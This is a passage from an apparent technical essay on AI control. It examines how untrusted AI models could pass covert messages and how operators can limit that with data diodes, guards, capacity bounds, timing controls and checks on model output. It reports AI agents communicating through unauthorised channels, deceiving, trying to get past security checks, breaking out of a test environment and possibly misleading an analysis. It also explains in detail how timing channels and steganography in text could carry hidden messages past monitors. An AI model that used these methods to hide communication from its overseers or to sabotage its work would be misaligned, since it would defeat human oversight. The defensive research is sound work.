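The agents often thought about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. The agents wrote most of their messages in readable text and discussed their deceptions openly in their reasoning. Neither METR nor OpenAI reported evidence of a hidden aim that lasted beyond the tests.

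The most surprising behaviour was self-sacrifice. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have risked that score to help others unless it thought it had already failed. Many of the volunteers did think so, which makes their sacrifice look less generous. But others shared discoveries when doing so brought them no obvious benefit. Training to collaborate could explain this even if the agents had no long-term plan. The explanation matters less to an operator than the fact that separate agents readily treated each other's success as worth pursuing.

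This evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand long transcripts. Other copies of that model had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. For the wiki agents, the researchers had only the agents' public posts, not their private reasoning.

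The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence of what capable agents can do with a shared service than of how often agents have hidden aims. A scheming model could use the same channels, and it would have more reason to conceal its messages. It would also have the common ground that Schroeder de Witt's note warned about. METR observed that agents often understood terse messages that lacked the necessary context, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

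### Whether closing visible channels favours hidden ones

Closing or penalising the channels that developers notice during training could also gradually make a model good at communicating in secret, even if nobody intended it and the model began with no wish to hide. Developers reward a model for successful attempts, which makes whatever it did in those attempts more likely. If agents do better when they communicate, and developers close or penalise every channel they notice, the attempts that still benefit from communication will be those that used a channel nobody noticed.

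OpenAI's review of its training records supports part of this argument. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents with no approved tool for working together improvised channels, and training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a side effect of training with its official collaboration tool. Willison suggests that training may also have taught the wiki agents which site to use, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote.

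The evidence that closing a channel pushed agents towards concealment is much weaker. Agents that had trained while the first board was open did set up a new one within days of the rebuild. But OpenAI was testing those agents in July, not training them, so the rebuild could not have changed their behaviour through rewards. The new board was also in the same repository and still mostly readable. The agent that started it did not know that others had opened a different board a few hours earlier. With tens of thousands of agents searching for help, several could easily have found the remaining paths independently.

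Removing a shared service before training starts is safer than penalising messages after a monitor detects them. If the service is removed, messages through it can never earn a reward, and the model gets no practice in using it. If messages are penalised, the model can avoid the penalty by hiding them instead of stopping. OpenAI's plans include removing communication paths and using automated reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, so the risk depends partly on how well those reward models detect disguised messages.

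Researchers could test the argument more directly by training three groups of copies of a model on tasks where communication helps, in an environment with one obvious channel and one obscure one. They would leave both channels open to the first group, remove the obvious one for the second, and penalise the third for using it. If the argument is right, the third group should move to the obscure channel more than the first, and keep looking for obscure channels in new settings. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to remove shared services before training and to keep at least one monitor whose findings never affect the reward. Developers should also remove impossible tasks where they can find them, because a model that can succeed honestly has less to gain from any channel.

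## Enforcing one direction with diodes and guards

An operator who can't remove a connection can still try to control which way information moves through it. Governments do this with *cross-domain solutions*, systems that control transfers between networks of different trust or secrecy. Many of these systems combine a *data diode*, hardware that lets data through in only one direction, with a *guard*, a device that passes only content that meets a stated policy.

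### How a data diode works

A fibre-optic link usually has two strands of glass, one for each direction. Each end has a light source for sending and a detector for receiving. The simplest data diode keeps only one strand, with a light source at the sending end and a detector at the receiving end. The receiving computer has no light source, so no command can make it reply over this link, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends.

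Most ordinary network software fails across a diode. Much of the internet's traffic follows the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts and the sender confirms. Across a diode the acceptance never arrives, so the sender gives up before sending any data. Once connected, a TCP sender also resends whatever the receiver has not acknowledged, and slows down when missing acknowledgements suggest congestion.

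Engineers get around this by placing a proxy, a computer that stands in for another, on each side of the diode. The proxy on the sending side completes the TCP exchange as if it were the destination, then extracts the data and sends it across with a simpler protocol that expects no reply. The proxy on the far side collects the pieces and opens a new connection to the real destination. The acknowledgement that the original sender gets means only that the nearby proxy has the data.

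That proxy can't detect when a packet is lost, so it has to send enough extra data in advance. If it splits a file into 1,000 packets, each with a 1% chance of being lost, the complete file will arrive about once in 23,000 attempts. Sending every packet three times reduces failures to about one file in 1,000 but triples the traffic.

An error-correcting code works much better. The proxy turns each group of 100 packets into 110, any 100 of which are enough to rebuild the group. A group fails only if at least 11 of its packets are lost, so the file fails about once in six million attempts, with only 10% more traffic. These figures assume independent losses. Real losses often come in bursts, for instance when the receiving computer can't keep up, so it also helps to spread each group's packets over time and send them below the rate the receiver can handle.

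The receiver can detect a gap if the packets are numbered, but it can't request a resend. Someone on the receiving side could phone the sender, but the phone call would be a return channel.

### A guarded transfer, step by step

A diode does not filter content. It will carry a virus or a stolen database as readily as a weather report, so the operator also needs a guard.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed design patterns for importing information from an untrusted source without also importing malware, and for exporting information without releasing more than intended. An operator who passes on an untrusted model's answers may face both problems at once, because the answers could harm the system that receives them and could leak any confidential files the model has read.

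The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises Australian organisations on cyber security, describes the main components of a guarded transfer in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Suppose the model that labels each of a company's contracts "renew", "renegotiate" or "end" returns its answers in a spreadsheet. The transfer could work as follows.

**Converting the spreadsheet to a simple format** removes many places where a model could hide information. A spreadsheet can contain hidden sheets, formulas, small programs and other files, and the order of its rows can also encode a message. A converter extracts each contract number and recommendation and writes them to a plain text file, one contract per line, in numerical order. The Australian guidance recommends conversions that keep the meaning but change the underlying data.

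A **protocol break** ends the connection from the model's network at a proxy, which discards everything except the text file. The file then travels onward over a new connection, through a diode if there is one. This stops any attack or signal in the details of the original connection.

**The guard checks each file against a schema**, an exact description of the allowed content, and rejects any file that doesn't match. Here, each line must contain the number of a contract that the company submitted, a comma and one of the three recommendations. Each contract must appear exactly once.

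**Release.** Before the file goes to its destination, a final check confirms that it came from the expected source and passed through every filter. The filters can sign the file to prove this. Some systems also require a person to approve the release, but the Australian guidance warns that people can't reliably spot hidden content without technical help, especially when there is a lot of material.

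The converter should come before the guard because it is the most exposed component, since it has to open a complicated file that may be malicious. If the file takes control of the converter, the guard will still reject anything other than a list that fits the schema. This protection depends on running the guard on a separate machine and keeping it simple enough to have few flaws. The Australian guidance also recommends resetting the components that process complex files after each session, so that a successful attack does not persist.

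### The design principles

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* groups its principles under three headings: suitable security mechanisms, secure design, and assurance that the system works and stays secure in operation. The table lists the principles that matter most for an untrusted model. The guidance does not discuss such models, so the right-hand column applies the principles to them.

| Principle | What the guidance requires | What it would mean for an untrusted model |
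|---|---|---|
| Block first | Block everything by default and pass only known good data | Approve particular forms of answer instead of listing forbidden content |
| Separation | Give each direction its own path and checks | Keep incoming files and outgoing answers on different links |
| No bypass | Leave no route around the checks, and inspect encrypted data | Reject any answer that the guard cannot read |
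| Defence in depth | Use redundant and varied components | Don't let one flaw defeat every filter |
| Flow control | Monitor the size, volume and number of transfers, and act on excesses | Limit the number of answers as well as their length |
| Simplicity | Remove every function the system does not need | Choose a form of answer that a short program can check |
| Secure failure | Usually, block all transfers if a component fails | Never fall back to a direct connection |
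| Opaque operation | Give the less trusted side no security-related feedback | Don't tell the model why the guard rejected an answer |

The US requirements overlap with these. The National Security Agency's "Raise the Bar" programme requires filters that are redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and impossible to bypass. Independent implementation means different developers write the filters, so a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the next.

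Following the principles is expensive. According to the Australian guidance, a cross-domain solution is likely to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size. The guidance suggests organisations first consider whether they can avoid the transfer or use an existing system. The same advice makes sense for an operator whose model could do its work without confidential files.

In May 2026, the British NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* rejected the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. The new approach treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions that gradually build confidence in the data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The agency is phasing out its original import and export patterns. For new designs, it has also largely replaced an older set of principles, which UKAuthority's *NCSC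 publishes principles for cross domain security* describes as 13 protections, each against a given type of attack. The individual controls remain useful, but an operator should now judge the whole path from the model to the person or program that uses its answer.

### The acknowledgement problem

Extra packets make loss unlikely, but the sender still never learns whether a message arrived. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) tried to restore acknowledgements without leaking much information. In their setup, a program called Low, on a less secret network, sends messages to a program called High, on a more secret one.

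Two older methods let Low send messages without receiving a reply. In the first, Low writes to a buffer (a waiting area for messages) on the high side, but it can't find out about errors. In the second, High reads from a buffer on the low side. Low doesn't know when High has read a message, so it may delete messages too early, particularly if High has crashed.

Acknowledgements solve these problems but create a covert channel. Even if every acknowledgement is identical, High can choose when to send it. If malicious programs control both ends, High can stop accepting messages until the buffer between Low and High is full. Low's next message must then wait until High removes one. High can wait one time step to send a 0 or two to send a 1, where a step is the shortest time an acknowledgement can take.

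Kang and Moskowitz calculated the capacity by counting how many different messages High could send in *k* steps. Each message ends either in a 0, which leaves *k* − 1 steps for the rest, or in a 1, which leaves *k* − 2. The number of messages is therefore

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which eventually grow by a factor of about 1.618 per step, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per step. If High also uses delays of three or more steps, the capacity rises towards one bit per step. With one-millisecond steps, that limit is 1,000 bits per second, even though the acknowledgements all look the same.

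### How the Pump works

The Pump, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, is a trusted device between Low and High. Its buffer holds up to *n* messages. The Pump acknowledges each message from Low once it has stored the message, whether or not High has accepted it. High sends its own acknowledgements to the Pump, which does not pass them on.

If the buffer fills, High can again control exactly when Low gets a reply. The Pump therefore slows Low to roughly High's pace. It keeps a moving average of how long High took to accept recent messages, and adds a random delay to each acknowledgement so that Low waits about that long on average. For example, if High has recently taken 10 milliseconds per message and the Pump needs 2 milliseconds to store one and reply, the Pump adds a delay that averages 8 milliseconds while the buffer has space.

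The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which makes longer delays increasingly rare but sets no maximum. A fixed maximum would help an attacker, because High could send an unmistakable signal by waiting longer than the Pump ever would by chance. A real device needs a cut-off, but the designers can set it far beyond the usual delays.

High can still signal to Low, but it takes much longer. To fill the buffer, High has to accept messages slowly. This raises the moving average, which delays the acknowledgements that would carry High's signal. For a buffer that holds *n* messages, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at less than 1/*n* of a conventional link's. A 100-message buffer would cut 1,000 bits per second to less than 10.

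This bound is not fully proven. Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways to exploit the Pump and assumed a particular relationship between the buffer size and the number of recent messages averaged. They did not completely analyse one of the three, in which High signals by changing the average itself, but they judged that the same bound would hold.

The Pump causes almost no slowdown in normal use, because Low would have to wait for a slower High anyway. Reducing the leak further does slow communication. The Pump could set Low's target wait to twice the recent average when the buffer is 80% full and three times the average at 90%, which would make it harder for High to keep the buffer full. If Low's waits are longer than High's on average, however, High runs out of messages and both programs spend time idle. A longer averaging window also limits signalling, but makes the Pump slower to adapt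 when High's workload really changes.

Whether a leak of 10 bits per second is acceptable depends on the secret. Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to measure the threat. Schroeder de Witt raises the same concern about AI agents in a note.

### What carries over to an AI model

The acknowledgement problem is often easier to solve for a model than for two networks. A small trusted program outside the model can send the answer, receive the acknowledgement and resend the answer if needed. The model's call has already ended, so the model learns nothing unless the operator passes the result to a later call. The Pump would be more useful if an agent kept working and could measure how long its messages took, especially if a copy of the model read them on the other side.

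Rules written for classified networks can also fail when the untrusted party holds the secrets, because they usually assume that the more secret network is the more trusted one. In the narrow-answer arrangement, the model is on the same network as the confidential files but is the least trusted part of the system. The Australian guidance recommends managing a cross-domain solution from the more secret side or through a separate connection. An operator should choose the separate connection here, since managing the guard from the model's network could let the model change the guard's settings.

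A diode works well for bringing files to the model in the narrow-answer arrangement. The answers need a separate way out, with a guard and preferably a second diode. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes two-way transfers this way, with a pair of diodes, each with filters suited to the data going through it. Both paths are easy to inspect, but information can still travel in a loop.

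That loop is a serious problem for the no-feedback arrangement. The model's reports can leave through a diode, but its next task has to come in. If an engineer includes yesterday's complaints in that task, the model receives feedback through an approved path. Diodes on both links can't prevent this, because the complaints travel in the permitted direction. The operator has to control what people and programs put into new tasks.

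Guards have a different weakness, which is that they can't fully check complex data. A guard can completely check a fixed field, such as a date within a certain range or one of three recommendations. It can't tell whether the recommendation is honest, but it can ensure that the field contains nothing else. Prose is much harder to check. The guard can remove formatting, limit the length and search for forbidden words, but it can't reliably determine why the model chose one phrase over another. According to the Australian guidance, the ways to hide data among valid data are "effectively unlimited". A system that handles complex data can therefore reduce the capacity of covert channels but is unlikely to eliminate them. This is the main security argument for typed returns, which are answers confined to a fixed form.

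### Hardware and software boundaries

Operators usually separate AI agents with software, such as firewalls, containers and virtual machines. These are cheap and easy to change, but they enforce the permitted direction through code and settings that may contain mistakes. The NCSC's new guidance is for organisations whose attackers can find or buy exploits for previously unknown flaws and combine several of these exploits. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC revised its guidance partly because AI can be used to find weaknesses. An untrusted model with this ability may be such an attacker inside the boundary, as agents demonstrated when they broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

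A data diode is much more secure than a software guard against a model that is good at finding software flaws, because no software flaw can reverse the link. An operator still has to make sure that nobody connects another cable or a wireless device, but a person can inspect a room for those more easily than millions of lines of code. A small, formally verified operating-system core such as seL4 is a middle option. It can enforce the direction in software, but the proof doesn't cover flaws in the hardware or in the proof's own assumptions.

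The diode does not protect the software around it. The proxies, converter and guard all read data that the model produced, so a malicious answer might take control of one of them. The attack would be harder because the model could not see error messages through the diode and use them to adjust its next attempt. However, a model with information about which programs the operator used might be able to practise on copies of them. An attack that needed no reply could also do damage on the receiving side.

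Restricting the model to a few fixed answers also makes the guard easier to secure. A program that checks for three permitted words can be very short, and engineers could even build the check into hardware. A guard that reads reports needs far more code, or another AI model, which gives an attacker many more potential flaws to exploit.

Hardware diodes are also impractical in some settings. Large models run on many processors that exchange data constantly in both directions, so a diode can sit at the boundary of the group but not between its processors. Copies of the model inside the group could still signal to each other through shared processors and caches. A company that rents a model over the internet can't install a diode inside the provider's data centre. It can control only what it sends to the provider and what its own systems do with the answers.

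If the operator owns the machines and a leak could do great harm, a diode on each path is probably worth the trouble. Otherwise, the operator will have to rely on software, and should keep any secret whose loss would be unacceptable out of the model's reach in case the boundary fails.

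## Calculating how much an answer can carry

A guard can force every answer into an approved form, but the model still chooses which approved answer to give, and that choice can carry a message. An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever code the model uses, so an operator can bound the size of the message by counting the possible values.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, chose the logarithm partly because it makes information add up as people expect. If two answers can each take eight values, there are 64 possible combinations. Each answer carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the pair carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An operator can therefore find the limit for many calls by adding the limits for each call.

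| Form of answer | Possible values | Most bits per call | Calls needed to send a 128-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| "Renew", "renegotiate" or "end" | 3 | 1.58 | 81 |
| One of eight labels | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 20 |
| A day of the year | 365 | 8.51 | 16 |

The count has to include every outcome the recipient can tell apart. If the model that labels contracts can also fail to answer, there are four possible outcomes instead of three, and the limit rises to 2 bits per contract. The total also grows with the size of the job. Three-way answers on 10,000 contracts could carry 15,850 bits, enough for about 2,000 characters of plain text. A report in free prose has so many possible versions that counting them gives no useful limit.

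### From bits to guesses

The number of possible answers also limits how much an answer can help someone guess a secret. Suppose a model has read a random six-digit code and may return one of eight labels. An outsider who guesses without seeing the label has a one in a million chance of being right. If the model and the outsider have agreed to divide the codes into eight equal groups, the label narrows the search to 125,000 codes. The outsider's chance is then eight in a million, and no other scheme can make it higher.

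This limit follows from a formula in Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) for the chance of guessing a secret in one try. Let *V* be the probability of the most likely secret, which is also an observer's chance of guessing correctly before seeing an answer. For each possible answer, the observer has a best guess. The probability that the model gives that answer and the guess is correct is at most *V*, because no secret has a probability above *V*. The observer's overall chance of guessing correctly is the sum of these probabilities, so with *k* possible answers it is at most *k* × *V*.

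Smith measures uncertainty by *min-entropy*, which is log₂(1/*V*). An answer with *k* possible values lowers the min-entropy by at most log₂ *k* bits. The reduction is exactly log₂ *k* bits if all secrets are equally likely and the same secret always produces the same answer.

Repeated calls can multiply the outsider's chance of guessing the code. After two answers with eight possible values each, the chance could be 64 in a million, and after seven, the outsider could know the code for certain. Allowing three attempts at the lock at most triples the chance.

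Smith proposed min-entropy because mutual information can badly understate this risk. For example, suppose two programs each read a random 64-bit number. One prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine bits. By mutual information, the first leaks 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But an observer of the first program learns the entire number one time in eight, while an observer of the second has one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it. Counting possible outputs shows the difference, since the first program has about 2⁶¹ and the second has 512.

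How much a series of one-bit answers reveals depends on the questions. If the secret is a six-digit code, twenty guesses at particular codes divide the possibilities into only 21 groups, but asking twenty times whether the code is above or below a well-chosen number can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to identify any code. A model that chooses what its answers encode can use the second method, so an operator should assume that each bit doubles the chance of guessing the secret.

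The bound is useful only for secrets that are hard to guess. If one patient in a hundred has a diagnosis, an observer who always guesses "no" is already right 99% of the time, and doubling that figure gives a bound above 100%, which limits nothing. Min-entropy therefore does not remove Schroeder de Witt's objection to bit limits.

### Messages in the timing

A model that can choose when to answer can send information even if all its answers are identical. Early formal models of information flow could be used to show that such a path existed, but not how fast it could carry information. Millen (1987) connected those formal models to Shannon's information theory, which provides a way to calculate the rate.

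The count of messages that gave the capacity of delayed acknowledgements works for any set of signals, as long as the channel never garbles them. If the signals last *a*, *b*, *c* and so on ticks, where a tick is any fixed unit of time, the number of different messages that last *T* ticks is

*N*(*T*) = *N*(*T* − *a*) + *N*(*T* − *b*) + *N*(*T* − *c*) + …

For long messages, this number grows by a constant factor *W* with each tick. Replacing *N*(*T*) with *W*ᵀ and dividing both sides by it gives

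1 = *W*⁻ᵃ + *W*⁻ᵇ + *W*⁻ᶜ + …

The capacity is log₂ *W* bits per tick, where *W* is the largest solution. Signals of one and two ticks again give 0.69 bits per tick. A model that could return each answer after either one or two seconds could send about 2,500 bits an hour this way.

Slowing down one of the signals may reduce capacity less than expected. Gligor notes that designers can delay error messages without slowing ordinary work much, because ordinary work rarely triggers them. Suppose a success message takes one tick and an error message takes ten. A simpler estimate of capacity assumes that the sender uses both equally often, which gives one bit every 5.5 ticks, or 0.18 bits per tick. But a sender trying to transmit as much as possible would use the slow signal only about one time in six. The equation accounts for this and gives 0.26 bits per tick.

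Millen later extended the calculation to channels where the time a signal takes depends on the previous signal. For Secure Xenix, the extended calculation gave about 48 bits per second for a channel that worked by filling the system's table of files in use. Another channel, which worked by trying to delete a folder, carried only about 0.5 bits per second, mainly because creating and deleting folders was slow.

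These estimates assume that no other program interferes and that the sender and receiver spend no time coordinating. Real senders will usually be slower, but an operator who wants an upper limit should not assume they will be. If a model has several channels at once, the operator should add up their capacities.

### What it costs to slow the leak

Noise lowers the capacity of a timing channel, but it also delays legitimate work. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) studied two programs that take turns on a processor. The receiver's job takes one tick if the sender stays idle and two if the sender submits a job. An unrelated third program adds noise by sometimes submitting a job, so a short signal may look like a long one.

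If this happens with probability *q*, and *p* is 1 − *q*, the equation for the capacity becomes

1 = *W*⁻² + *c* × *W*⁻¹, where *c* = *p* × *q*^(*q*/*p*).

With no noise, *c* is 1 and the capacity is 0.69 bits per tick, as before. If the innocent program lengthens a tenth of the short signals, the capacity falls to 0.49. If it lengthens half of them, the capacity falls to 0.18, and a one-tick job takes 1.5 ticks on average. The capacity reaches zero only if the innocent program lengthens every short signal.

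The trade-off can be much worse. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database that keeps copies of some records at several levels of secrecy. An update goes through only if everyone who holds a copy accepts it, so a program with access to secrets can send a bit by accepting or rejecting an update. Designers could disguise the signal by making every participant reject some updates at random. With 13 participants besides the sender and receiver, each rejecting 10% of updates, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but a legitimate update then needs almost five attempts on average.

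Blurring the receiver's clock can limit timing leaks with less slowdown. Gligor cites a method called "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between the time a program sees and real time. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. This works between two agents on the operator's own machines, but not if the receiver is a person outside who has their own clock.

Fixed release times can close a timing channel completely. Suppose a model takes between 5 and 40 seconds to answer, and the operator releases every answer exactly 60 seconds after the request. The timing then carries no information, but each answer arrives 20 to 55 seconds later than it could have. If the model misses the deadline, the system must send something like "no answer", which counts as another possible value. Metere's monitor for AI agents can also add random delays, which are less disruptive but only reduce the timing channel's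 capacity.

If the operator instead releases answers at the end of each minute, most will arrive sooner, but the model can choose the minute in which each one is released. If the model can take one or two minutes per answer, the capacity is 0.69 bits per minute, a sixtieth of what it would be with one-second steps.

Padding also limits how much information a report's length can carry. A report of between 1 and 1,000 words can carry about 10 bits in its word count. If the operator pads every report to 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 words, its length can carry only 2 bits. Padding them all to 1,000 words removes the channel. Padding adds data but doesn't require a long wait, since a simple program can add the filler after the model has finished.

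### The Orange Book thresholds

The best-known official limits come from the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computer systems, usually called the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second as "high" capacity. Many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and the guideline's rationale was that a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could display it.

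At the low end, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings under the guideline, because many were deeply embedded in the design of the systems and expensive to slow further. The third threshold, 1 bit in ten seconds, is for monitoring. Wherever possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed this rate, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

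Gligor criticises the lower two limits because no specific security policy justifies them and because the right limit depends on the secret. In one example, the secret is a collection of 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, would leak about 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Administrators would also have a good chance of noticing such a long transfer.

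The other example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak it in under 11 minutes, leaving an attacker most of that time to use it. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would take almost nine hours to send. A limit five million times higher would be enough for the images.

### Short secrets

Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain indefinitely, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that takes one tick to carry the first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third and so on. Its average rate falls towards zero, so its capacity is zero, yet it carries a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their examples also has zero capacity, but it carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that.

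Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a *small message criterion*, which sets the limit on short leaks that the operator will tolerate. It specifies the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. An operator might decide that no one should be able to send 10 bits about a key within eight hours with 90% accuracy. They did not recommend particular values, and they expected operators to tighten the criterion for more sensitive secrets. Hélouët and Roumy later used the same name for a different rule, that a covert channel must carry messages of any length.

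The criterion suits AI models well because a call to a model may return one answer and then end, so its average bit rate over a long period means little. It is more useful to count the total bits that all calls with access to a secret can send before the secret expires.

An operator can use the guessing bound to set a limit on this total. Suppose the operator wants to keep an outsider's chance of guessing a six-digit code below one in 10,000. The chance starts at one in a million, so it must rise less than 100-fold. Six yes-or-no answers could raise it 64-fold and seven could raise it 128-fold, so the operator should change the code once the calls that have read it have given six answers in total.

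Metere's monitor also keeps a budget of bits for each destination, but the budget refills at a set rate. This works well against the theft of large files, but poorly for a password that stays the same for a year, because a model can leak the password a few bits each day. A secret like that needs a budget that never refills.

### Sabotage with a single bit

All these calculations put a limit on how much someone can learn from an answer, but not on how much harm acting on it can cause. Suppose an untrusted model reviews changes to the software that controls a power station, and can reply only "approve" or "reject". If one change contains a flaw that would shut the station down, the model can cause the shutdown by approving it, which takes only the one bit that the operator allows it to send.

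The model could do this without leaking anything. If it approves every change, its answers do not depend on what it has read, so they have zero mutual information with any secret. This reviewer meets even the strict standard of noninterference while letting every flaw through. A more careful saboteur might review every change honestly except the one that matters, and its record would look excellent until then.

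Counting the permitted answers does give a limit on sabotage, but often a useless one. Suppose the operator will act on any of *k* permitted answers. The most harmful answer can do no more harm than all *k* answers combined, which is *k* times the average harm of a random answer. So if there are eight permitted answers and a random one would cause a disaster one time in a million, a model choosing among them could raise the chance to at most eight in a million.

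For the power station, however, a random answer would approve the flawed change half the time. Doubling that probability gives 100%, so the limit provides no protection. Permitting more answers can also make a safe system dangerous. With 20 bits, the model has about a million answers to choose from, and it could cause a disaster every time even if only one of them were harmful.

Limiting sabotage therefore requires checking what the operator will do after each answer and what would happen if that answer were wrong. A short list makes this practical, because someone can work through two or eight possible answers but not every possible report. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle relies on this kind of check as well as on short answers, because its designers must believe that every answer on the list is safe. An operator cannot assume that "approve" is safe when the change itself may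 be dangerous.

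## Hidden messages in ordinary text

An operator can count the possible answers only when the list is short. Many useful tasks need several paragraphs of prose, and prose that makes sense to a reviewer can also carry a message to somebody else. Careful reading is a poor defence, because researchers have proved that, under widely accepted assumptions, no practical test can reliably detect a well-hidden message. An operator can do better by re-running the model on a trusted machine, which can show whether somebody tampered with its text, or by rewriting the text, which can destroy much of what it hides.

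### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) traces the modern study of hidden messages to a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters. Encryption would hide the plan but show that they had something to hide, and the warden punishes anyone who writes in code. They therefore need to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows every method Alice and Bob might use and lacks only a secret key they agreed on beforehand.

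Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Innocent letters follow one probability distribution, *C*, and letters with hidden messages follow another, *S*. Cachin measured the gap between the two by their relative entropy:

*D*(*C*‖*S*) = the sum, over all possible letters *x*, of *C*(*x*) × log₂(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)).

This is zero only if every letter is equally likely under both distributions, in which case the warden can do no better than guess.

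Suppose half of all innocent letters mention the weather, but 60% of letters with hidden messages do. A warden willing to falsely accuse 5% of innocent prisoners would catch only 6% of guilty ones after one letter, but more than 99% after 400 independent letters. In general, the warden's chance of missing the messages shrinks exponentially as letters accumulate, at a rate set by the relative entropy, which is about 0.03 bits per letter in this example. A sender who writes often therefore has to imitate innocent letters very closely.

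Cachin warned that a relative entropy of zero can be meaningless. If innocent letters were random strings of ones and zeros, an encrypted message would look exactly like them, and the relative entropy would be zero. But no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on how realistic the description of innocent letters is.

### Why entropy is the ceiling

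Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that Alice can imitate innocent letters well enough to defeat any warden with realistic computing power if and only if two conditions hold. First, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, must exist, as most modern encryption already assumes. Second, Alice must be able to sample from the innocent letters she might have written at that point in the correspondence. The warden in their proof knows the method, can look up the probability of any letter and can choose the message Alice hides, but still cannot tell whether she has hidden it.

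The letters must also vary. If prison rules dictated every word, Alice would have no choices to make and could hide nothing. The more varied the innocent letters are, the more she can hide, up to a limit set by their entropy.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose prisoners may send only printed greeting cards, and the most popular card makes up an eighth of innocent post. The min-entropy of innocent post, which depends only on the most likely card, is then 3 bits. To hide 4 bits in each card, Alice would need 16 possible messages. Each card must have only one meaning for Bob to decode it, so the popular card could stand for only one of the 16. If all the messages were equally likely, that card would make up at most a sixteenth of Alice's post, half its normal share, and a warden who counted enough cards would notice.

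Computing power sets a separate limit. If Alice knows nothing about innocent letters except how to produce samples, the number of samples she needs grows exponentially with the number of bits she hides in one letter. Hiding 20 bits would take about a million samples. Hopper and colleagues called the source of samples the weakest point of their method, because a person can't write many independent replies to the same letter.

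Language models remove both difficulties. A program with access to a model can restart it from the same point any number of times, and can read the probability of each possible next word directly instead of estimating it from drafts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that methods built on language models can hide almost as many bits in a response as its entropy.

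These results describe what a program with a secret key can do when it controls a model's output. They do not show that a model can do the same unaided while it writes an answer. An operator should treat the entropy of the text as an upper limit on how much information a model can hide in it, though the model may hide much less.

### Why a model leaves no innocent baseline

A prison warden can collect letters that Alice wrote before she had anything to plot, but an operator has no such collection for a model that writes all its own text. If the model has been hiding messages since its first day of use, the archived text contains them too. The relative entropy between today's output and the archive would then be about zero, and the comparison would not reveal the hidden messages.

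Text from another model is a poor baseline for detecting hidden messages. Two honest models trained by different companies differ in word choice, and so do two versions of the same model. With enough text, a statistical test will flag those differences whether or not either model's text contains a hidden message. Human writing on the same subjects would be no better, since its style differs even more.

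The one exception is when the operator distrusts the software that runs the model, rather than the model itself. The operator can then run the model again to find out exactly what the honest output would have been.

### When the serving software is the sender

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Somebody who takes control of that software can instead pick tokens that spell out a hidden message. Each token is still a plausible choice under the model's probabilities, so the text reads well.

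Rinberg and colleagues were concerned with thieves using this method to steal a model's weights, the numbers that define it. The method could also help an untrusted model that is good at breaking into computers. If such a model took control of the software that serves it, it could send messages through text that its own calls would never have produced.

The defence relies on the software deriving its random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, so the choices are not truly random. With the same model, input and seed, a second run should pick the same tokens.

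For this check, a gateway between the servers and the outside world records each input, output and seed. A separate trusted server randomly selects some of these records and computes which token the seed should have produced at each position. It can process the whole recorded answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than generating the answer again one token at a time. If the recorded token differs from the expected one, the server estimates how likely an honest run was to produce the recorded token.

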